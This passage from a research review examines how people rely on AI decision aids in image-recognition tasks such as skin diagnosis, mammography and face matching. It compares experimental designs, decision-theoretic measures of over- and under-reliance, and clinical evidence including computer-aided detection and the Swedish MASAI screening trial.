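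In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers changed some of the AI's probabilities so that they favoured a random wrong diagnosis. Each test had seven images with the AI's genuine output, two with altered output and eight that patients had taken themselves. The typical participant gained 9.5 percentage points from the genuine output and lost 6.3 from the altered output. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the altered output. If about two thirds of first answers were right, as in the main experiment, the 6.3-point loss amounts to roughly one right answer in ten.

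A smaller experiment measured this kind of error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists each classified 100 images as melanoma or an ordinary mole. They then saw their first answers again beside the AI's and could change them. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, they knew how well the classifier performed. Each dermatologist was right at first and the AI wrong on about ten images, and they over-relied on the AI in 39% of these cases, changing to the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy still rose from 65.0% to 73.6%.

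### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect how much people follow an aid.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Dratsch and colleagues | Tschandl and colleagues, altered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | A probability for each condition | One category | A probability for each diagnosis |
| **Wrong suggestions** | The AI's own errors | 12 of 40, after ten right ones | Two altered images in each test |
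| **First answer** | None, or in a separate reading | None | Just before the advice |
| **Measure** | Weight given to all predictions | Accuracy when the aid was wrong | Change in accuracy when the aid was wrong |

The form of the advice affects what counts as following it, because a radiologist can move part of the way towards a probability but has to accept or reject a category. Judging from experiments that varied the order, people probably follow an aid somewhat less when they answer before seeing its suggestion, so answering first may have reduced the harm in the skin experiment. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which probably made participants follow the aid more.

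The studies differ most in what they measured. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an average weight across all predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues focused on the trials in which the aid was wrong. A person can give an aid too little weight and still make serious errors by following it. Suppose again that 15% of X-rays show a condition. A radiologist puts its probability at 30%, and the AI wrongly puts it at 95%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, their estimate rises to 59%, and they now think the condition is probably present. A study of wrong suggestions would count this as over-reliance.

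Yet an ideal reader who could not have known that this prediction was wrong, and whose own evidence was independent of the AI's, would have gone up to 98%. As with the Fort Sill slides, errors on wrong suggestions are not enough to show that people rely too much on an aid. In the mammography experiment, however, the gap between experience levels suggests that a skilled reader could have caught many of the wrong suggestions.

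### When the aid misses a cancer

A suggestion can also mislead by omission. If software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an unmarked cancer may look safe. The aircraft experiments could not test for this kind of error.

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a pilot study of AI-aided mammogram reading in July 2026. Ten readers judged mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers chose 60 cases, including 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. The tool had really made these errors, but they were far more common in the study than they would be in a clinic.

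For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Readers did better with the tool on women it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. The tool gives each marked area a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before.

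Both changes could also have come from a stricter criterion for calling women back, which would lead readers to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without the tool first, so a control group that read the cases twice without it would help separate the tool's effect from that of the second reading. The 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly provide another test, because readers should detect fewer of them if their criterion became stricter and more if they followed the tool.

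Eye tracking provides some evidence that readers searched less thoroughly. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, a very small difference compared with the fall in detection. AuntMinnie also reports slightly shorter fixations on these cases, but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives the same figures for the false alarms.

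Another eye-tracking study, from 2025, had a more favourable result. According to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it. RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the study, reports that the AI helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. The two results are compatible because the Nottingham researchers deliberately included many of their tool's errors, and a tool can improve accuracy overall while making readers worse at detecting the cancers it misses.

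### Whether expertise protects people

Several experiments found that experience makes people harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

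A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar difference between early-stage and advanced radiology trainees. Misleading risk estimates nearly halved the early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers. Advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with accurate ones.

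Experts also tend to gain less when the aid is good, because they have fewer errors to correct. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), an AI called PanDerm helped 41 clinicians diagnose skin images. Accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent, 12% among the middle group and 6% among the most competent. As in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, the aided clinicians did no better on average (80%) than the AI alone (81%).

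These results don't show that experts are better at deciding when to follow an aid. Someone who recognises a harmless feature will reject a false alarm about it whatever they think of AI. To separate skill at the task from skill at using advice, researchers have to compare people who gave the same first answer with similar confidence.

Tschandl and colleagues inferred participants' confidence from how quickly they answered. When the AI contradicted experts' first answers, the experts switched 30% of the time if they seemed confident and 54% if they did not. With the AI's help, experts' accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points when they seemed unsure but did not improve when they seemed confident. The least experienced participants often accepted contradictory advice even when they seemed confident. This suggests that experts may know better when they need help, but only about 15 participants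 had more than ten years' experience, and the margins of error are wide.

About 48% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did better with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. All were practising professionals, so their experience may have varied too little to show a difference like the one between beginners and specialists. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own skill at the task more accurately gained more from AI.

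## Design choices compared: which controls support which conclusions

The six families of experiments differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly. The table describes one example of each: the Fort Sill slides, Bartlett and McCarley's dots, Carragher and Hancock's first face-matching experiment, the photograph experiment in which Almog told some people that a researcher would review their use of the AI, Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft, and Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-rays. A dash means no information.

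| | Soldiers | Dots | Faces | Photographs | Aircraft | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of advice** | Before the answer in one version, after it in the other | Before the image | With the image | After a first answer | After a first answer | With the image |
| **Unaided baseline** | Separate group | Same people, order varied | Same people, always first, plus a control group | First answers | First answers | Same people, other conditions |
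| **Second-look control** | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **The aid's errors** | Simulated | Random draw, unrelated to the image's difficulty | Real system's answers, reversed near its threshold | Working classifier's own | Assigned at random | Working classifier's own |
| **Stated accuracy** | 60, 75 or 90% | 93% | 97.6% | 85% | Only a description of testing | – |
| **Prevalence** | Soldier in about half | Colours assumed equal | Half mismatches | 16 categories | – | Condition in about 15% |
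| **Feedback** | Error totals for some (answer-first version) | After every trial | None | – | In practice only | – |
| **Incentives** | Coupons (answer-first version) | Points in one of three experiments | – | Bonus for accuracy | – | $120 prize for some |
| **Participants** | 91 students | 108 volunteers | 99 people online | 220 people online | 9,016 adults | 227 radiologists |
| **Wrong-advice trials per person** | 23 to 90 of 226 | About 7 of 100 | 2 of 84 | 7 or 8 of 50 | 4 or 5 of 10 | No fixed number, since the advice was a probability |

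### Whether the aid improved accuracy

People who score higher with an aid than without one may simply have had more practice. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a study of colon scans, describes two ways of handling this. Inexperienced readers examined every case without the software and again two months later with it. Experienced readers examined every case three times, at least a month apart, once unaided and twice with the software in different roles, and the researchers randomised the order of the three readings. A long gap helps people forget the cases, but only randomising the order prevents a general improvement at the task from looking like a benefit of the software.

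If the order is fixed, any benefit from practice goes to the second reading and biases the comparison in its favor. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with an aid and, at least two weeks later, without it, so practice would have made the aid look worse than it was. The Nottingham mammography study used the opposite order, so practice would have made the aid look better than it was.

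In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, 18 doctors read each X-ray, looked at the software's output and then read the X-ray again. The software is licensed as a second opinion, and doctors are supposed to use it this way. The design measures the combined effect of the software and the second look, which a hospital deciding whether to buy the product might reasonably want to know. It cannot show how much of the gain came from the second look, which the hospital could have without buying anything.

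Readers also give different answers when they judge the same case twice. *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules* reports that five readers recommended follow-up for 60 patients with lung nodules, first unaided and later with software. Depending on the reader, between 18% and 42% of the recommendations changed. On average, 13% moved up a category and 15% moved down. Ordinary inconsistency would produce similar shares of upward and downward changes, but so would an aid that corrected mistakes in both directions. A group that read the cases twice without software would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In Carragher and Hancock's face-matching study, the "offline" group served as this kind of control, and its accuracy hardly changed.

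### Whether the advice caused the change

Some people would have changed their answers without the advice, so comparing first and final answers does not isolate its effect. None of the six experiments in the table measured how many people would have done so.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how often people change their answers with and without advice. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% when it matched. In a supplementary experiment, people who could revise their answers without seeing any advice changed 4.0% of them. So about 29 of the 32.7 percentage points came from the advice.

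A correction of four points makes little difference to a switching rate of 33%, but it could account for most of a rate of 6%. Spontaneous changes are probably also more common when people are guessing, as many participants in the aircraft experiment seem to have been. If people doing a hard task would change 15% of their answers on a second look without advice, and they switch on 25% of disagreement trials, more than half of the switches that seem to be caused by the advice would be spontaneous.

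A second look can improve accuracy even without an automated suggestion. If a participant first judges 70 of 100 images correctly, then changes 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, they gain six right answers and lose three or four. Without a control condition in which people look again unaided, researchers would attribute that net gain to the aid.

Agreement trials cannot replace a no-advice control. Nobody who changes an answer on these trials is following the aid, but agreement itself can discourage people from reconsidering. In Glickman and Sharot's data, people changed only 0.3% of their answers when the AI agreed with them, compared with 4.0% when they had no advice.

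Some researchers leave agreement trials out. In a pilot for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the ten students changed an answer after seeing advice that matched it. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore showed advice only when it differed from the participant's first answer, and told participants so. This saves time, but participants never see how often the aid agrees with them, which is one of the few clues to its accuracy when they get no feedback.

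Researchers can also establish cause by assigning the advice at random. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates supposedly found by facial recognition software. In one task, the researchers randomly gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. Participants tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. Because the scores were random, differences between the faces cannot explain this result, even though participants gave no answer before seeing the scores.

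By randomly assigning advice, researchers can measure how much people's answers depend on it on average, but they cannot identify which particular answers changed. Carragher and colleagues distinguish "simulated" aids, whose errors researchers base on a real system's performance on the same images, from the entirely fictitious aids used by Fysh and Bindemann and by Howard and colleagues. A fictitious aid is enough to show that labels influence people, but a simulated one gives a better idea of whether people would catch real software's mistakes.

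### Whether people treat machines differently from other people

To find out whether the source of advice matters, researchers have to give people identical advice under two labels. Otherwise any difference in behaviour could come from the advice itself. Horowitz and Kahn did this, as did Howard and colleagues.

Glickman and Sharot varied both the true source of the advice and its label. Their AI called 65% of the groups of faces sad when half were, while people who had learned from the same kind of data called 55% sad. Four groups of 50 participants then received advice from either the AI or people, labelled either correctly or as the other source. The participants' own judgements became most biased when the AI's advice was labelled as AI, and did not become more biased when people's advice was labelled as human. The two mislabelled groups fell in between. A researcher comparing only the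 correctly labelled groups could have attributed the whole difference to people's attitudes to machines, when part of it came from the AI's more biased advice.

Questions about preference provide weaker evidence. Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 101 people who had matched faces with an aid that was right 97.6% of the time. Those who said they would choose a computer's help again had gained 12.9 percentage points from the aid, while those who said they would prefer a person's help had gained 5.6. But the question came after the task, so people may have preferred the computer because it had helped them. Nobody in the experiment received advice labelled as human, so the results cannot show that anyone would have treated a person's advice differently.

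### Whether people rely on an aid too much

Researchers disagree about how to label the outcomes. Suppose someone's first answer is wrong, the aid is right, and the person switches to the aid's answer. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third scheme, which measures how far technology dominates people's decisions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten followed the first scheme, ten the second and two the third.

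All three schemes judge a decision by how it turned out. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that before calling people's decisions biased, researchers should compare them with the best response to the information those people had. For example, taking an umbrella because rain was forecast is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

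This standard applies only if participants could in principle have worked out the best response. They need to know which answers are possible and how each will be scored. They also need enough information to judge how likely each answer is to be right, such as how common soldiers are in the photographs and how often the aid errs. Hullman and colleagues do not require a cash bonus, but researchers should judge participants by the same scoring rule they were told.

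If participants have this information and still fall short, there are four possible reasons. They may start with the wrong idea of how common each kind of image is, misread the advice, combine it badly with what they already believed, or choose an answer that does not fit their own beliefs, perhaps through inattention. If they lack the information, they may also have been sensibly solving a different problem from the one the researcher had in mind.

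Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. At least 14 paid participants a flat rate, so a careless answer earned as much as a careful one.

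An experiment that fails this test can still show that an aid helped. If people randomly assigned to use the aid score higher than those without it, the aid helped them, whatever they knew. Failing the test only limits what researchers can say about the quality of people's decisions.

### Working out the best response

Suppose someone looking at a photograph is 70% sure that it contains a soldier. An aid then suggests that there is none, and she knows that the aid is right 90% of the time, whether or not the photograph contains one. Before the aid responded, the chance that it would be right and she would be wrong was 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance of the reverse was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Given that they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

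If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the participant should switch, because she should keep her own answer only if she is more than 90% sure of it. But in about one in five cases like hers, switching will turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a researcher who judges by outcomes will count the switch as over-reliance.

The best response also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the chance of a soldier after the aid's suggestion is still 21%, but missing a soldier is five times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss is then 1.03 for answering "no soldier" (five times the unrounded probability) and 0.79 for answering "soldier". She should now keep her first answer, "soldier", even though it is probably wrong. A researcher who never told participants how bad each mistake was could not say whether keeping or changing the answer was correct.

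The calculation assumes that her 70% confidence is realistic and that the aid's errors are independent of hers. A real aid may do worse on the photographs she finds difficult. If it is right on only 75% of the photographs about which she is 70% sure, the chance that it is right when it contradicts her falls from 79% to 56%. If it is right on fewer than 70% of them, she should ignore it. She cannot work out the aid's accuracy on these photographs from a stated average of 90%, so even participants who know an aid's overall accuracy may not know enough to use it perfectly.

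### Following the aid too often, or at the wrong times

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this standard measurable. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and everything else on the screen, and picks the answer more likely to score well.

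Suppose someone disagrees with an aid on 60 images. She is unsure on 40 of these, and the aid is right on 36 of them. She is confident on the other 20, and the aid is right on only six. Always following the aid would give 42 right answers, and never following it would give 18. The better of these, 42, is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on the 40 images and overrule it on the 20, which gives a benchmark of 36 + 14 = 50.

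Suppose she follows the aid on half of each group. She gets 20 right when unsure and 10 when confident, a total of 30, which is 20 short of the benchmark. Someone who also followed the aid 30 times, but only when unsure, would get 42 right. Guo and colleagues would attribute eight of the 20 lost answers to following the aid too seldom (reliance loss) and 12 to following it on the wrong images (discrimination loss).

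This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because the explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. A reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix.

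Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment in which Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found that the order of advice had no clear effect. People who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion came closer to the ideal rate of following the AI but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The two effects partly offset each other, which may be why overall accuracy did not clearly differ.

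In a third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained hardly anything from the human answers. The participants therefore had almost no chance of doing better than the AI alone. Researchers can detect this problem in advance by calculating the benchmark from trial data.

The method needs a first answer that is independent of the aid, and it considers only a choice between two answers, so it does not suit radiologists who can settle on a probability in between. The benchmark is hard to calculate when every image is unique, because a computer can "predict" after the fact which answer was right in each case. Guo and colleagues' main results use a version of the benchmark that has this flaw and so overstates ideal performance, but they reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases.

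### When people at work lack the information too

It may be realistic to withhold the software's error rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms from participants, since people at work seldom have this information. A border officer may not know how often the software errs, and nobody tells a radiologist exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

Hullman and colleagues reply that people at work have their own goals and beliefs, which they do not bring into an experiment. Participants who have to guess what the experimenter wants will guess differently from one another, and this variation does not represent the variation among border officers. Researchers can still describe what uninformed participants do, but should not call it faulty.

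The reply is convincing about the word "biased" but doesn't resolve the practical concern. If uninformed participants follow many wrong suggestions, uninformed officers may well do so too, and the consequences for travellers will be the same whether or not the officers' decisions were reasonable. The remedy, however, depends on why people follow wrong suggestions. They need better information if they are responding sensibly to poor information, but training or a different interface if they are misusing good information.

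By this standard, the dot experiments provide some of the strongest evidence of poor decisions. Volunteers knew the aid's accuracy, could learn their own accuracy from feedback and, in one experiment, earned points for right answers. The face-matching participants also knew that their aid was almost always right, but they got no feedback on their own accuracy. The aircraft experiment provides much weaker evidence because participants never learned how accurate their advisers were.

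### Pay and stated accuracy

Paying for accuracy seems to affect how people use advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for every wrong answer. People under this pressure relied on an AI's advice more appropriately, which suggests that experiments with flat pay may underestimate how well people use an aid when they care about the result.

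*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Access to an AI made them less willing to decline, even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. For example, a radiologist who would otherwise have ordered another scan might accept a doubtful suggestion. Most recognition tasks cannot detect this effect because they force people to choose an answer.

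Almog offered participants a bonus for accuracy and told them the AI was 85% accurate, yet they followed it less when they expected a researcher to review their use of it. Almog infers that they replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time. Participants apparently also cared about something other than the bonus.

Stating an aid's accuracy is useful only if the figure holds for the images participants see. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins criticises an experiment in which experimenters told workers that an AI was 85% accurate and gave them practice examples that matched this figure. In the test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, leaving it 58% accurate. Collins objects to calling people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. Hullman and colleagues found milder versions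 of this problem in several studies, where participants learned how accurate a system had been on a large set of examples and then saw a selection on which it did better or worse.

### Six errors and 130 people

A realistic aid rarely errs, so experiments with one provide little data on how people respond to errors. Hua and colleagues' 129 participants each saw six wrong suggestions, and on average their first answers were probably right on fewer than three of those six pairs. A wrong suggestion could mislead participants only on pairs they had first answered correctly.

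Even if all the wrong-advice trials counted, the results would be less precise than they look. Suppose 130 people each see six wrong suggestions and follow half of them. If the 780 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. They are not independent, because some people are more easily led than others and some errors are more convincing than others. A better formula is

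variance of the average = (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between images ÷ number of images) + (remaining variance ÷ number of trials)

Suppose the rate of following wrong suggestions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people and 15 between images. These figures are invented but plausible. The margins of error are then as follows.

| Design | Margin of error |
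|---|---|
| 130 people, the same six images for everyone | ±13 points |
| 1,300 people, the same six images | ±12 points |
| 130 people, the same 24 images | ±7 points |
| 130 people, six images each from a pool of 60 | ±6 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people hardly helps, because the main uncertainty is whether those six images are typical of the aid's errors. The margin that accounts for variation between images is a little too narrow, since six images give only a poor estimate of that variation. Ignoring the variation would give a margin of about five points, which would describe how other people would respond to the same six images but would not cover responses to new errors by the aid.

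The last row of the table shows that the margin halves if different participants see errors on different images, with no extra work for anyone. Fysh and Bindemann gained this advantage by rotating their labels. Barragan and colleagues, by contrast, used 14 pairs of faces, two of which showed celebrities and served only to check that participants were paying attention. Any conclusion from their study about face matching in general therefore depends on 12 pairs, however many people judged them.

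Comparisons between groups are often more precise than the rate for a single group. If two groups see the same six errors, an unusually convincing error will raise the rate at which both are misled but will have little effect on the difference between them. An experiment can therefore give good evidence that one display misleads people more than another without establishing how often either would mislead them in practice.

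A comparison based on too few errors can be fragile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that West Point cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but this finding depends on 20 mistakes by 236 cadets. Each cadet saw only about one wrong AI suggestion in the easier rounds. These data are enough to detect a large difference between groups, but they give almost no evidence about whether a few cadets were easily misled or many were misled occasionally.

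### Trade-offs that no design escapes

If an aid is right 99.9% of the time, someone would have to judge about 6,000 images to see six errors, which would take over eight hours at five seconds per image. Experimenters therefore add errors so that they can measure over-reliance precisely, but the added errors may make people more careful than they would be with the real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Saving the errors for the end of a session, as Fysh and Bindemann did in one experiment, lets people get used to an accurate aid first. However, this works only once per participant, and the errors then coincide with fatigue.

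Prevalence creates a similar difficulty, because a realistic set of mammograms contains very few cancers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* addressed this by training readers on sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%, so that they learned to dismiss the software's many false prompts. This prepares readers for realistic conditions, but the main test still needs many cases to include enough cancers.

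Researchers who want to know which answers an aid changed need a first answer, but most tools show their suggestions with the image. Requiring a first answer may alter how people use the aid, and earlier suggestions can affect later first answers, as they did in Green and Chen's experiment. Glickman and Sharot's participants called 49.9% of the groups of faces sad before they used the biased AI. By the last block of trials with it, they called 61.4% sad before seeing its answer. Collecting all the first answers before introducing the aid keeps its suggestions from affecting them, but then people must judge every image twice, and memory and practice become problems again.

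Telling participants how accurate an aid is lets researchers judge their decisions, but many people who use such tools at work have no reliable figure. Researchers can give the figure to a random half of participants. If the informed half do much better, not knowing the aid's accuracy explains part of the problem. If they do no better, as in Carragher and Hancock's separate experiments with and without a stated accuracy, publishing error rates is unlikely to help much. Neither half has the knowledge that comes from using the same system for months, which an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce.

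## Whether laboratory results hold in high-stakes work

Laboratory experiments are fairly consistent on whether an aid improves or worsens people's performance, but the size of the change can be very different in practice. Breast screening offers the best comparison because researchers have studied it in both laboratories and clinics. There is much less field evidence on military targeting, border control and police work.

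### Agreement between laboratory tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as they do in recognition tasks. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group.

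People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average aided person would beat about 74% of unaided people. But people with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the face-matching and skin-image experiments, too, aided people improved but rarely did better than their aid.

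People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, while people detecting fake hotel reviews went from 55% to 69%.

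Part of the pattern would arise anyway, because people who mostly keep their own answers but accept a few good corrections will finish slightly above their own unaided score. They will then beat the AI if they started ahead of it and trail it if they started far behind. The bird result does require good choices, however, because people who flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI would have scored only 77%.

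The same researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

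This confirmation is useful, but it comes from rather different experiments. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI and excludes simulated aids and simple classifiers, which rules out most of the recognition experiments described so far. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which matters because many recognition experiments recruit online. The 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant.

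Results varied widely around both averages, so neither can be used to predict what will happen with a particular aid. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks researchers choose to study may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

### Computer-aided detection in the clinic

US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, after promising studies with test sets of mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

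*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports a laboratory study in which 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers had been missed at screening and diagnosed later. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the detection software and 42% with it. But the share of women without cancer whom they recalled for further tests also rose, from 17% to 24%.

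About a quarter of the women in that study had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the software changed radiologists' readings in ordinary screening as much as it did in the laboratory, they would recall about 70 more healthy women per 1,000 screened and find an average of 0.5 more cancers. The trade-off between extra recalls and extra cancers found would therefore be far worse in a clinic than it was in the test set.

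Seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002 had results of this kind.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were too large to be chance, but the increase in the share of cancers detected could have been chance, because only 156 women in the period after adoption had cancer. Later data suggested less harm. According to NEJM Clinician, an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006 found that recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted the software, while the share of cancers detected did not change.

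The software showed no benefit on digital mammograms either. In US data from 2003 to 2009, radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain, and they correctly cleared healthy women equally often. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. This looks like over-reliance on the software when it marked nothing, but these radiologists typically used it for over 90% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual.

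### How radiologists read when nobody's health is at stake

Radiologists may also work differently in a laboratory. For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Their decisions were better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory, and varied less from one radiologist to another.

The laboratory set contained an unusually high share of abnormal cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Either could have affected the radiologists, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Missing information, such as earlier mammograms, may also matter. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that test sets reflected the clinical performance of a group of radiologists reasonably well, provided they could see each woman's earlier mammograms.

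If radiologists perform worse in the laboratory than in practice, laboratory comparisons will make AI look better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review whose results fit this pattern. In laboratory studies of digital mammography, AI ranked a mammogram with cancer above one without it 87% of the time, compared with 81% for radiologists. AI and radiologists performed about equally well when researchers used the decisions radiologists had originally made in screening programmes.

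Conclusions about under-reliance depend on how accurate the aid is compared with its user. Rejecting its suggestions looks unwise when the aid is clearly more accurate. But if the two are equally accurate in the clinic, a radiologist who overrules the aid in half of their disagreements may be doing nothing wrong.

### The Swedish screening trial

The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening is MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total.

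In MASAI, the radiologists saw the software's risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the image without the software's marks and then with them, but did not have to record an answer in between. They also had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the software was obviously wrong. MASAI therefore tested a new way of organising the work and provides no switching rate to compare with laboratory results.

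Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The detection rates in the first row come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

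| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase above 18%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

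Judging from the figures, the AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show which.

The MASAI result is much better than would be expected from the mammography experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, or from the history of computer-aided detection. It does not contradict them, because radiologists in MASAI could have followed some of the software's mistakes and still found more cancers overall. Cancer is also rare enough in screening that most radiologists would seldom see one the software had missed.

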